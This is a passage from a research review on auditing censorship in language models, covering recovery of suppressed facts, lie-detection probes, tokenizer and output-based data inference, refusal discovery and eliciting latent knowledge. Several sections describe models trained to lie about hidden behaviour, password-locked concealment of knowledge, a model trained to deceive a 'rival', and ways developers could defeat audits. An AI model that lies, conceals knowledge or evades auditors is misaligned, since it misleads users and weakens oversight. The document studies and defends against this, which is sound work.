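None of these methods gave the model any information about the censored subjects. The fine-tuning data that worked best came from Qwen3-32B, which is itself censored, so the model couldn't have learned the facts from a Western model's answers. Details such as the charge against Liu Xiaobo must therefore have been in the weights already.

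A few of the facts are easy to guess. For example, the facts for a question about why an incident in a Hong Kong metro station led to rumours and distrust include that police used force there. A method that made the model write more would produce some of these facts by luck, and answers in the changed format were much longer. But more guessing would also lead to more mistakes, and the share of contradicted facts fell with every method in the table.

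The false claims in the censored models don't seem to have fully displaced the facts, since a few unrelated examples were often enough to bring them back. By contrast, the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents mostly kept false claims that were plausible, even when challenged.

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions also points to suppression. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the post-trained version's activations on harmless text. The two versions then matched on other subjects but still differed sharply on those that are politically sensitive in China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such difference. This would be expected if Alibaba added the censorship in post-training, though the test can't show that it did so on purpose.

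Casademunt and colleagues also found that the honesty of the training data explains only part of the improvement. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard collection of general instructions and answers, made the models more truthful too, though less so than the honesty data. Filling the prompt with random conversations also made them more truthful.

Further training alone isn't enough to remove the censorship. Training on the original Alpaca answers helped, but training on the same questions with answers rewritten by DeepSeek-V3.2 brought no improvement. The researchers suspect that the original answers, which a Western model wrote, moved the censored models towards non-Chinese values. That can't be the whole explanation, because the most successful honesty data came from Qwen, a Chinese model. Nobody has yet established how much the further training and the shift in values each contribute.

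Whatever the cause, the Alpaca result is strong evidence of suppression, because the facts returned after training on unrelated data. This matches the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, in which training on unrelated Wikipedia articles brought back suppressed knowledge but not missing knowledge. Anyone who has a model's weights could therefore train it on unrelated text to test whether a fact is suppressed or missing.

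*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions of R1 that developers fine-tuned on factual answers to the questions it used to refuse. This reduces refusals, but it also teaches the model the facts, so the new answers aren't evidence of what R1 had learned before.

### Detecting false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested lie detection, which classifies an answer as true or false instead of trying to improve it. They counted an answer as truthful if it stated more than half of the facts, contradicted none and had an honesty score above 50, and as untruthful if it stated at most half and scored 50 or less. They excluded all other answers.

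The simplest method used the censored model itself as the detector. The researchers showed it one of its own answers as though another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In another version, they asked the model directly whether the answer it had just given contained anything inaccurate or biased.

The table gives each method's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of untruthful answers it flags and the share of truthful answers it passes. Guessing would score 50%.

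| Detector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The model judging its answer as another's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The model asked about its own last answer | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Qwen3-32B came close to the uncensored judge when its answers were presented as another model's. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 95.5% of its untruthful answers but also 29% of its truthful ones. The 29% figure is uncertain because the model gave few truthful answers, only about 31 judging by its reported error rates. When asked about its own last answer, it did worse than guessing, reporting errors in 52% of truthful answers and 21% of untruthful ones.

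The recovered facts are better evidence that a model has the suppressed knowledge than its flagging of an official answer. A model that flags the answer probably has some knowledge that conflicts with it, but not necessarily knowledge of which fact is wrong. The question also covered bias and evasion, so the model could have flagged the answer for its propagandistic tone without any knowledge of what happened.

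The probes are harder to interpret. The researchers trained them on 306 pairs in which the same true statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, followed an instruction to be accurate and then an instruction to be inaccurate. Surprisingly, a probe trained on such material can classify answers about Xinjiang at all. In earlier checks on the ten practice questions, the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random false answer above a random true one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In the final test, the Qwen3-32B probe caught 86% of untruthful answers but also flagged 43% of truthful ones.

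The probes follow a method from earlier work whose reported results were too high. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold for calling something a lie. After correction, the original probe caught 73% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, down from the reported figure of at least 96%.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) later used the same 90 questions and got much better results from probes. The researchers trained the probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of them containing a statement that the conversation itself shows to be false, such as a wrong report of what a software tool returned. On political falsehoods from six models, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. The researchers used only answers that a judge rated as either clearly false or fully truthful, which makes the task easier.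 Half-true answers, which are common in censored models, might be much harder to classify.

A method that works on political falsehoods may not work on other kinds of lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie about hidden behaviour and used the models' written reasoning to check that they held the beliefs they denied. A probe like the one Casademunt and colleagues used had a median balanced accuracy of 85% on ordinary models told to lie, but only 52% on the models trained to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues did better on seven models from that project and one of their own, with an AUROC above 0.9 on five of the eight.

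### What the test leaves out

No method removed all the falsehoods. At best, 17% of Qwen3-32B's answers still contained a false claim, more than four times GPT-4.1-mini's rate. An investigator without an answer key would have to decide which answers to believe, perhaps using a lie detector that also makes mistakes.

The answer key also contains only facts that GPT-4.1-mini mentioned at least three times in 20 answers, so a censored model gets no credit for stating any others. This makes GPT-4.1-mini's own score of 97.8% partly circular. Gemini 3 Flash checked the facts, but the two models were trained on much of the same web text and could share its errors. The test questions are in English, and the same methods might recover less in Chinese, because Waight and colleagues found that models' answers about China are more favourable in that language.

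The most important limitation is the choice of questions. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to ask about the best-known aspects of each subject, and they wanted questions that the censored model sometimes answered correctly. The training text very likely contains facts this well known. It may lack a few of them, since the selection rule didn't require a correct answer, but a village protest that censors erased from the web had almost no chance of appearing in the test. Recovering 73% of the tested facts therefore doesn't mean that the model contains 73% of what China censors.

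Even in this test, after honesty fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B neither stated nor contradicted 6.6% of the facts in any of its ten answers. The model may not have learned these facts, may still be suppressing them, or may have left them out as minor details. Its activations might help distinguish the first two cases. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) proposes a measure of how tightly a model's activations cluster around a name. Across ten models, the measure distinguished well-known names such as Harry Potter from invented ones that the models could not have learned. It is meant for checking whether a developer has really deleted knowledge from a model. To use it on political censorship, an auditor would still need to know which names to test.

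## Whether outputs reveal how the training data were curated

Casademunt and colleagues knew before they started which subjects China censors. An auditor of an unfamiliar model may have no list of censored subjects and would have to work backwards from the model's answers, which can't establish on their own what someone did to its training text.

As the example of the 700 critics showed, heavy censorship in one country and a lack of criticism in another can leave exactly the same documents. A developer who trains a model on each country's documents with identical settings will then get the same weights both times. The two models will answer every question identically, so an auditor cannot determine from their answers which country has the censors.

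The formula for the training corpus makes the argument general:

q(x) = (1 − λ) · p(x)s(x)/Z + λ · r(x)

Outputs reveal at most q. Any q could have arisen without censorship, if people wrote exactly what is in the corpus (p = q), every document survived (s = 1) and the state added nothing (λ = 0). Nearly any q could also have arisen with censorship. For any p that gives some probability to every document in the corpus, each document could have survived with probability s(x) = c · q(x)/p(x), where c is small enough to keep s(x) from exceeding 1. Then p(x)s(x) equals c · q(x) and the normalising constant Z equals c, so dividing p(x)s(x) by Z gives q(x) again.

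In the invented province described earlier, all of these histories lead to a corpus in which 3.5% of the documents criticise the governor:

| History | Critical share of what people would have written | Share of criticism that censors delete | Official share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Deletion only | 50% | 96.4% | 0% |
| Deletion and flooding | 70% | 95% | 66.5% |

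The history with flooding produces the same corpus as the others only if official documents read just like ordinary favourable ones. Real official text has phrases of its own, which can leave traces in a model.

Traces of this kind are one way to tell the histories apart. Another is to use a reference corpus as a stand-in for p, the text that people would have written freely. Text in another language can serve as the reference within a single model, as in the audits that compared Chinese answers with English ones. But Waight and colleagues point out that a company could close the gap between languages by secretly translating every question or by extensive fine-tuning. State media would still influence the answers, but auditors could no longer detect that influence by comparing languages.

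Records of deletion, such as an archive of censored posts, give an estimate of s. An older copy of a model can sometimes serve as such a record. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack on models retrained from scratch without certain data, which is supposed to be the safest way to remove it. An attacker who can query both the original and retrained models can extract some of the removed data. With state censorship, there may be no earlier model trained on the deleted text.

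All of these aids depend on assumptions, as the comparison of Baidu Baike with Wikipedia did.

### Phrases that a model has memorised

In the second of their six studies, Waight and colleagues looked for official wording in commercial models. Models memorise only a small part of their training text, mostly passages that occur many times, so the researchers wanted phrases that were common in state-coordinated media and rare elsewhere. They used lasso regression, which picks out the most predictive features from a very large number, to find the 1,000 sequences of 20 words that best marked a document as state-coordinated. For comparison, they found 1,000 sequences typical of other Chinese web pages, using only pages that overlapped very little with their state collections.

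They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted the phrase as memorised if the normalised edit distance between the two was below 0.4, which roughly means that changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the model's ending into the real one.

In January 2025, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as those for the ordinary web phrases. The researchers estimated that the state phrases had higher entropy, meaning they were less predictable, so easy guessing is unlikely to explain the result. They also got similar results with 30-word sequences and with short paragraphs chosen at random.

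This is good evidence that the models trained on official wording. It doesn't show how much of the training data was official wording, because 3% to 10% is a share of the tested phrases. It also doesn't show how the wording got there. Even a model trained on an uncensored web would have learned some official phrases, since journalists everywhere quote the Chinese government.

A model's failure to complete a text is weak evidence that the text was missing from its training data, because models don't memorise most of what they train on, so the method is nearly useless for finding deletions. Researchers have developed many other tests of whether a particular text was in a model's training data, known as membership inference, but *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) cites work in which many of them did little better than chance on language models.

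A developer could defeat the phrase test by removing repeated passages before training, or by adding a filter that blocks long quotations. The model could still learn the official view from text that expresses it in other words.

### What the tokenizer reveals

Before training a language model, developers build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Many companies that keep their models private still publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate the cost of a query. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which learns its tokens from a sample of text. It starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, merges it into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times.

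Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, realised that the order of the merges reveals what kinds of text the sample contained. For example, the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joined a semicolon to a line break, which is a sign of a lot of computer code. At each step, the merged pair m must have been at least as common as every other pair k:

Σ αᵢ · cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ · cᵢ(k)

Here αᵢ is the share of category i in the tokenizer's training text, and cᵢ is how often a pair occurs in a sample of that category after the earlier merges.

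Suppose the text contains only English and Chinese, and α is the English share. Pair m occurs 10 times per thousand bytes of English and once per thousand bytes of Chinese, while pair k occurs 4 times and 7 times. If the tokenizer merged m first, then 10α + (1 − α) ≥ 4α + 7(1 − α), so English must have made up at least half of the text. Later merges add similar limits, and an optimisation program finds the shares that fit them best.

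On tokenizers trained on known mixtures of five languages, the method estimated each language's share with a typical error of about 0.02 percentage points. The error was more than one percentage point for mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and Wikipedia, because these share most of their vocabulary. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5's.

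An auditor of censorship would want to distinguish state-controlled Chinese news from independent Chinese news, which is more like telling books from Wikipedia than telling English from Chinese. Hayase and colleagues didn't try this. The auditor would also need samples that closely resemble the real training text. When the researchers used Wikipedia to represent languages that the tokenizer had learned from general web pages, the typical error for ten languages rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points.

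The tokenizer's training text can also differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first Llama model, but Hayase and colleagues inferred that books made up 23.1% of the tokenizer's training data. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture of text.

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examines more than 1,600 long Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's models. Many of these tokens seem to come from junk web pages. The researchers used some of them to estimate how much of GPT-4o's Chinese training data was polluted, but they had no way to check the estimate.

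*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) repeats a report that GPT-4o's Chinese tokens include "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China", and treats them as a sign that much of the training data came from state-controlled media. That conclusion is too strong, because the first phrase is a Party slogan that critics and foreign newspapers also quote, and the second is the country's official name.

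### Rare tokens

Rare tokens can be better evidence than common ones that a developer used a particular dataset. Suppose a string has to occur 1,000 times to become a token. A string that occurs 50,000 times elsewhere will become one whether or not the developer used the dataset. But a string that occurs 400 times elsewhere and 700 times in the dataset will become a token only if the developer used it.

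*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced tests of this kind and found tokens distinctive enough for them in OpenAI's and DeepSeek's tokenizers. Jain and colleagues improved on these tests by measuring how much of a dataset consists of rare tokens. They trained 8 to 20 comparison tokenizers, some with the dataset and some without it, to judge what is normal.

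An auditor could use this method to test whether a company built its tokenizer from a known collection of state scripts. In principle, the same test would work on an archive of deleted posts, and a negative result would suggest that the posts were missing from the data. But smaller datasets are harder to detect, so the test might miss such an archive even if the company had used it. The posts could also be missing because the company's quality filter had rejected them.

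Jain and colleagues tested several defences and found that none fully worked for commercial-size vocabularies. For example, deleting the rare tokens weakens the signal, but the dataset's unusual words then break into more fragments than expected, which an auditor can also detect. A developer can avoid the test by keeping the tokenizer private, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.

### Fingerprints of a dataset

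Curation by developers leaves marks in text that a trained model can recognise more reliably than people can. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) studied seven open corpora that different teams extracted from Common Crawl. They trained a small language model (160 million weights) to identify which corpus a passage came from. It was right 88% of the time when distinguishing C4 from FineWeb. Two machine learning researchers who studied examples and then sorted 100 passages were right 63% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

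The fingerprints come from formatting, vocabulary and subject matter. One team's software often put blank lines between sentences, for instance, which makes its corpus easy to recognise. To see how much such details matter, Mansour and Heckel altered the passages from C4 and FineWeb and trained a new classifier each time:

| Version of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence | 83.2% |
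| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Rewritten with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Word frequencies only | 63.5% |

Formatting explains much of the difference between the two corpora, but not all of it.

The researchers then tested whether a corpus's fingerprints also appear in the output of models trained on it. They generated text from three base models, each trained on a different corpus, using a single token as the prompt. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the right corpus for 89.15% of the generated passages, almost as often as for passages from the corpora themselves (89.76%).

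This result means that a model's outputs carry information about how developers filtered its training text. The test was easy for the classifier, though, because it had examples from all three corpora and each model had learned from only one. Chat models are harder to test this way because they usually respond to a single-token prompt by offering to help.

Censorship by deletion is much harder to detect than a change in formatting, because it leaves the surviving documents unchanged and alters only the proportions of different documents. Mansour and Heckel call this a fundamental limit of their method, since a classifier will make many mistakes if two datasets contain the same kinds of text in different proportions.

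In the invented province, 70% of documents are critical without censorship and 10.4% after deletion. The best classifier would label every critical document uncensored and every favourable one censored. Given equal numbers of documents from both corpora, it would be right (70% + 89.6%)/2, or about 80%, of the time. If censors instead deleted all discussion of a single event that took up one document in 10,000, the best classifier would be right only 50.005% of the time. An auditor who collected random text from the model would have almost no chance of noticing the deletion.

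### Estimating the mixture from outputs

Classifying many passages can also give a rough estimate of the proportions in which a developer combined several sources. Mansour and Heckel tried this on a model trained on books, computer code, Common Crawl and Wikipedia. The proportions in its random outputs were close to those in its training data. With a classifier also trained to recognize three other sources, they found almost no outputs that resembled scientific papers or the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, neither of which the model had trained on. Some passages from Common Crawl did look like C4, which is an extract from Common Crawl.

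Outputs can reveal that a source is missing if the source would have been large and the auditor thought to include it in the list.

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, improved such estimates by correcting for the classifier's known mistakes. They first measured how often it confused each kind of text with every other kind. If C is the table of these rates, π the true shares in the model's output and p̄ the shares that the classifier reports, then on average

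p̄ = Cᵀπ

and a computer can search for the π that fits best. They scored the result by its overlap with the mixture that the developer had documented. If the true shares are 60% and 40% and the estimate is 70% and 30%, the overlap is 90%.

With six broad categories, the overlap was 94% to 95% for three of the four models and 79% for the fourth. It fell to between 62% and 66% with 17 categories, and to 30% with 87 programming languages. Detecting political censorship usually requires finer distinctions than the one between code and Wikipedia, so the results with more categories are probably the better guide.

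The correction also depends on the list of categories being complete and on each kind of text looking the same in the model's output as in the reference data. An auditor who didn't list local news about a strike as a category would never discover that it was missing.

### From flagged answers to a share

With only two kinds of text, the correction takes one line of arithmetic. Ahmed and colleagues found that CensorshipDetector, their classifier trained on two encyclopedias, flagged 93% of articles from Chinese state media and 13% of articles from the *New York Times*. Let π be the share of a chatbot's answers that resemble sanitised text. If those error rates also hold for chatbots, then

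share flagged = 0.93π + 0.13(1 − π)

π = (share flagged − 0.13)/0.80

If the detector flags 33% of the answers, the estimated share that resemble sanitised text is (0.33 − 0.13)/0.80, or 25%. The raw 33% is too high because the detector would flag 13% of the answers even if none resembled sanitised text.

With 1,000 independent answers, chance would shift the estimate by at most about four percentage points in 95% of cases. The error rates are a much bigger worry, since they may differ between news articles and chatbot answers. If the detector wrongly flagged 25% of ordinary chatbot answers instead of 13%, the estimate would fall to (0.33 − 0.25)/(0.93 − 0.25), or about 12%. If it wrongly flagged 33%, the estimate would be zero. An auditor should therefore measure the error rates on answers from chatbots with a known history, but such chatbots are hard to find.

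Even a perfect estimate of 25% wouldn't mean that 25% of the training data was sanitised, because a single answer can draw on many documents and post-training changes how all of them affect the answer.

The detector's score wouldn't establish that censorship was the cause, either. Ahmed and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in both Chinese scripts. Its answer in Traditional characters described camps and persecution, while its answer in Simplified characters described festivals and dancing, then attributed recent tensions to "some social, religious and political factors". That vague phrase could come from sanitised text, from post-training that rewards neutral answers on disputed subjects, or from uncensored authors who dislike political arguments. The detector analyses only the words, so it would give the same score in each case.

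Comparing these answers with the chatbot's answers about ordinary subjects would help rule out its general style as the cause, but would not help rule out post-training for political caution.

Waight and colleagues accept that each of their findings, taken alone, has other possible explanations, some of them benign. They argue that state influence on the training data best explains all six studies together. This is a reasonable way around the identification problem, because a rival explanation would have to account for the memorised state phrases, the Llama experiment and the pattern across 37 countries, as well as the tone of the answers. But the argument depends on the combined evidence, so someone with only one model's outputs can't make it.

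### Finding out what a model refuses to discuss

Refusals are easier to study than missing text because they can be observed directly. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for refused topics without a starting list. The program writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as a claim to remember the full list of forbidden topics, and lets the model continue. For each topic the model names, the program has the model write six requests for help, then tries to get the model to answer them. If at least half of the attempts end in refusal, the program records the topic and uses it to search for related ones.

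The researchers tested the program on Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published the data they used to teach it to refuse. The data cover 36 topics. The researchers report that the program found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, although their breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model what it refuses to discuss revealed 28 topics and took fewer prompts.

The advantage was clearer on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Direct questions did not reveal the model's refusals on politically sensitive Chinese topics, but the program found refusals on subjects such as Taiwan, human rights and censorship itself. Naseh and colleagues had found almost no censored answers in models of this type, so the results appear to depend heavily on the questions.

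The researchers also examined a version of this model that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. The full version passed, but a compressed version, which stores each weight with less precision, refused questions on ten groups of topics that the full version answered. Perplexity was serving the compressed version to customers and fixed the problem by April 2025. An auditor therefore needs to test the exact version that people use.

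Skipped reasoning was an unreliable sign of censorship in the DeepSeek model. The model nearly always skipped its reasoning when it refused a request, but it also did so before many harmless short answers, so in a balanced set of 300 responses, only 60% of those without reasoning were refusals.

The search finds suppressed subjects only where the model refuses, so it would miss a model that answers but describes a detention camp as a training centre. Rager and colleagues also say that they can't identify the source of a refusal without access to the training data. A developer may have deliberately taught the model to refuse, or the model may have generalised from something else.

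The method requires an interface that lets the user write the start of the model's reply. Claude's interface allowed this when the researchers ran their tests, but the interfaces for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not. A developer could block the method by removing this feature or by training the model to resist the method.

### Traces of deliberate forgetting

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen information from a finished model and leave everything else intact. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found that it leaves traces. They trained classifiers that could tell the outputs of original models from those of unlearned copies with over 90% accuracy, even when the prompts were unrelated to the removed subject. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models, and a model's internal activations gave a clearer signal than its text. They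 also found that a classifier trained on one model often worked on others.

A classifier with 90% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the models it flags if unlearning is rare. Suppose 5 models in 100 have undergone unlearning and the classifier is right about 90% of models of each kind. On average, it would correctly flag 4.5 of the 5 and wrongly flag 9.5 of the other 95, so only about a third of the flagged models would have undergone unlearning.

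Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tried to identify which information a developer had removed from a model. They tested 258 models and four unlearning methods, and identified the removed items with up to 99% accuracy. They point out that even when nobody can retrieve a fact from a model, there may still be evidence that somebody wanted it removed. Such evidence could be very useful to an auditor of censorship, but the auditor would first need a list of candidate items to test.

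The traces may partly result from clumsy methods. *Seamless Deception* (2026) notes that some unlearning badly damages a model's fluency, which would make it easy to spot. The researchers instead studied models that conceal knowledge unless the prompt contains a password. Some of their methods didn't harm fluency, and classifiers could still detect the concealment, even on subjects and models that weren't in the classifiers' training data. However, larger models concealed knowledge better. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for unlearning, so it isn't clear whether detection will get easier as models grow.

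Nearly all of this concerns changes to a model that already had the knowledge. If censors removed the text before training, the model had nothing to unlearn. A developer who wanted to avoid detection could also filter the corpus rather than alter the trained model, using the approach O'Brien and colleagues took with hazardous biology.

### Looking for deleted text

The methods differ in what they can detect and in how a developer could defeat them:

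| Method | What it can detect | What the auditor needs | How a developer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised phrases | Added text | Outputs and a collection of state text | Remove repeated passages or block long quotations |
| Tokenizer inference | Added text, broad mixtures and perhaps a missing dataset | The tokenizer and sample text | Keep the tokenizer private or build it from other text |
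| Fingerprints and mixture estimates | Added sources, or the absence of a large listed one | Free-running outputs and samples of each source | Rewrite the training text or imitate another model |
| Detector of sanitised text | Resemblance, whatever its cause | Outputs and reliable error rates | Change the model's style |
| Refusal discovery | Suppressed subjects that the model refuses | Control over the start of the reply | Withdraw that control, or replace refusals with false answers |
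| Unlearning traces | Knowledge removed after training | Outputs or activations, and examples of unlearning | Filter the text before training |

Training one model on another's answers can make the two much harder to tell apart. When Mansour and Heckel fine-tuned a Qwen model on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, a classifier's accuracy in distinguishing the two fell from 97.4% to 79.8%.

None of these methods is well suited to finding scattered documents that censors deleted before a developer collected the corpus. An auditor could look for an unexpected gap in the model's knowledge instead. This requires a set of comparison events that received about as much coverage outside the censors' reach as the event in question, but which nobody censored. The formula that Marosi and Antal derived for partly missing examples can then run backwards:

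f = (observed odds − odds(0)) / (odds(1) − odds(0))

Here f is the fraction of the expected text that reached the model. With the same figures as before (90% correct on the comparison events and 20% with no record), a score of 53% on the suspicious event gives an f of about 0.10, so the model seems to have learned from only about a tenth of the expected text.

No one appears to have tried this on political events, and the original formula predicted several skills poorly. The auditor would also have to rule out suppression first, perhaps with the methods Casademunt and colleagues used, because a model that has learned the answers but does not output them would produce the same low score.

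Even then, a low f wouldn't prove censorship, since f would be just as low if local people had written little about the event because it didn't interest them.

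## Latent knowledge and honesty under adversarial filtering

An auditor with access to a model's weights can examine its activations as well as its answers. If the model has learned about a massacre, its activations may encode what happened even when it describes the event as a parade. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even where nobody can check the answer. Most research on ELK assumes that the model has the knowledge, but censoring the training text can make that assumption false.

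### The guarded vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary building called the SmartVault to explain the problem. An AI system operates the building's machinery to protect a diamond. The system's predictor receives a camera's view of the room and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge some of the predicted videos, and the system learns to choose actions whose videos they would like.

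Some actions produce a good video without protecting the diamond, such as replacing it with a fake or tampering with the camera so that it always shows a diamond. A person watching the video wouldn't notice. But the predictor could only get the video right by working out that the camera would be tampered with, so that information should be somewhere in its computation.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters could do well in this training:

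- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's own information about the room into terms people understand.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

Both reporters give the same answers as long as nothing fools the person. They differ when the tampering is too clever for people to spot, which is when the owner needs the reporter. If the people labelling the training examples ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistake.

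For a model trained on censored text, the human simulator corresponds to a reporter that answers the way someone who has read only the permitted newspapers would.

### When the model has nothing to report

In the vault, it is reasonable to assume that the predictor knows about the tampering, since it has to predict the tampering's effects. Censors, however, change the text before a model trains on it, so the model can learn to predict that text well without knowing anything about the event they removed. Similarly, a predictor trained only on footage from a camera that somebody had rigged years before would need no information about the real room to predict that footage.

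What an honest model should answer depends on what the censorship did to the fact:

| Condition of the fact | What the model believes | Honest answer | Does the user learn the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | The true account | The true account | Yes |
| Absent | Nothing definite | "I don't know" | No |
| Displaced | The false account | The false account | No |

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) was designed to recover facts that a model has learned but does not state. Cywiński and colleagues extracted artificial secrets from models, and Casademunt and colleagues recovered most of the facts they tested from censored Qwen and DeepSeek models.

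If a fact is absent, a better probe won't help. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show how an auditor might recognise this case. They asked a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, but the model always answered "yes", so it was right 50% of the time. A probe on its activations nevertheless distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance.

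Most of this knowledge was visible without a probe. The gap between the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.89, but the model was so biased towards "yes" that "no" never scored higher. Correcting this bias with a single number raised accuracy to 81%. An auditor who can see a model's output probabilities should therefore check them before looking for hidden knowledge in the activations.

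The same checks gave a different result when the model had to follow an ant through a long list of moves. The AUROC was 0.54 for the output scores and 0.58 for the probe. The model apparently hadn't worked out where the ant was, so there was almost nothing to recover.

An auditor could run both checks on questions about a censored event. Low scores on both would suggest that the fact is absent, though a probe can also miss knowledge stored in a more complicated form. But if the fact is displaced, both checks could give a clear but wrong answer.

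### Honest and wrong

Honesty differs from truthfulness in that it means saying what one believes, whether or not it is true. *The MASK Benchmark* defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, similarly call a model dishonest when its output contradicts knowledge encoded in it. By either definition, a model that has learned only the official account of a massacre is honest when it repeats that account.

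Accuracy and honesty also diverge in ordinary models. Across the 27 models tested in MASK, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

The MASK benchmark would have trouble detecting dishonesty in censored models. It measures what a model believes by asking it neutral questions about a claim and checking that the answers agree. This works if the model lies only under pressure, but a censored model may consistently give the official answer to neutral questions too. MASK would then record that answer as the model's belief and count the model as honest but inaccurate, even if the model had learned the true account and post-training had suppressed it. The benchmark also counts only explicit falsehoods as lies, so a model could describe Tiananmen Square's architecture and leave out the killings without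 being counted as lying.

Training a model to state its beliefs could fix a suppressed fact, which the model knows but doesn't state. If a falsehood has displaced the fact, the model needs new information, and training it to state its beliefs wouldn't help and might make it state the falsehood more readily.

When a model hasn't learned a fact, the honest answer is that it doesn't know, but models often guess instead. The model that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist probably did this. MASK has a separate category for models whose answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, and doesn't count them as lying, but a user who believed a wrong guess would still be misled.

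### A thousand labelled statements

To train a probe for truth, auditors need statements labelled true or false. If the labels come from a censored source, the probe can learn to detect something other than truth.

Suppose an auditor labels 1,000 statements about a country's history as true or false using an official encyclopedia, which is right about 900 of them and wrong about 100. Suppose also that a probe could use the model's activations to detect either whether a statement is true or whether the official record says it is true. A probe that perfectly tracked the truth would match 900 of the labels, while one that perfectly tracked the official record would match all 1,000.

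| Training statements | Probe for truth | Probe for the official record |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90% | 100% |
| The 900 with correct labels | 100% | 100% |
| Those 900 plus 10 disputed ones, correctly labelled | 100% | 98.9% |

Training on all 1,000 statements favours the probe for the official record. A truth probe that gave each answer a probability of 90% would have an average penalty of about 0.47 bits, while a confident probe for the official record would have almost none. More statements from the same encyclopedia wouldn't help, since they would contain the same proportion of errors.

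Now suppose a filter removes the 100 statements on which the encyclopedia is wrong. Both probes match every remaining label, so the data can't be used to distinguish between them. Training will find whichever feature is more prominent in the activations, or some mixture of the two.

The filter also hides the problem. An auditor who checked 30 of the original 1,000 labels at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error, but the filtered set contains none.

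The remedy is to add disputed statements labelled from an independent source. With the 900 filtered statements, even ten of these favour the truth probe, though ten might be too few to have much effect on it. If the 100 wrong labels were still there, it would take more than 100 correctly labelled disputed statements to outweigh them. The auditor also has to choose facts that the model has learned. If the model has learned the false version of all ten, the correct labels won't match anything it represents as true and may confuse the probe.

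In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma-2-9B on a small game in which it reports a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". In conversations with allies, the true number always matches the answer the game requires, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing", so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either.

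On conversations with rivals, that probe had an AUROC of 0.006, so its scores were almost perfectly backwards. The activations still encoded the true number, because a probe that Jayabahu trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on them. An auditor who used only the first probe might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

The training data alone don't determine whether such a probe will track the truth. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret number was, and in those models, probes trained only on allies mostly tracked the truth, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.97.

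Recovering the secret number in the game is much easier than recovering historical facts, because the prompt contains the number and the probe may just be detecting a copy of it. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement.

### Looking for truth without labels

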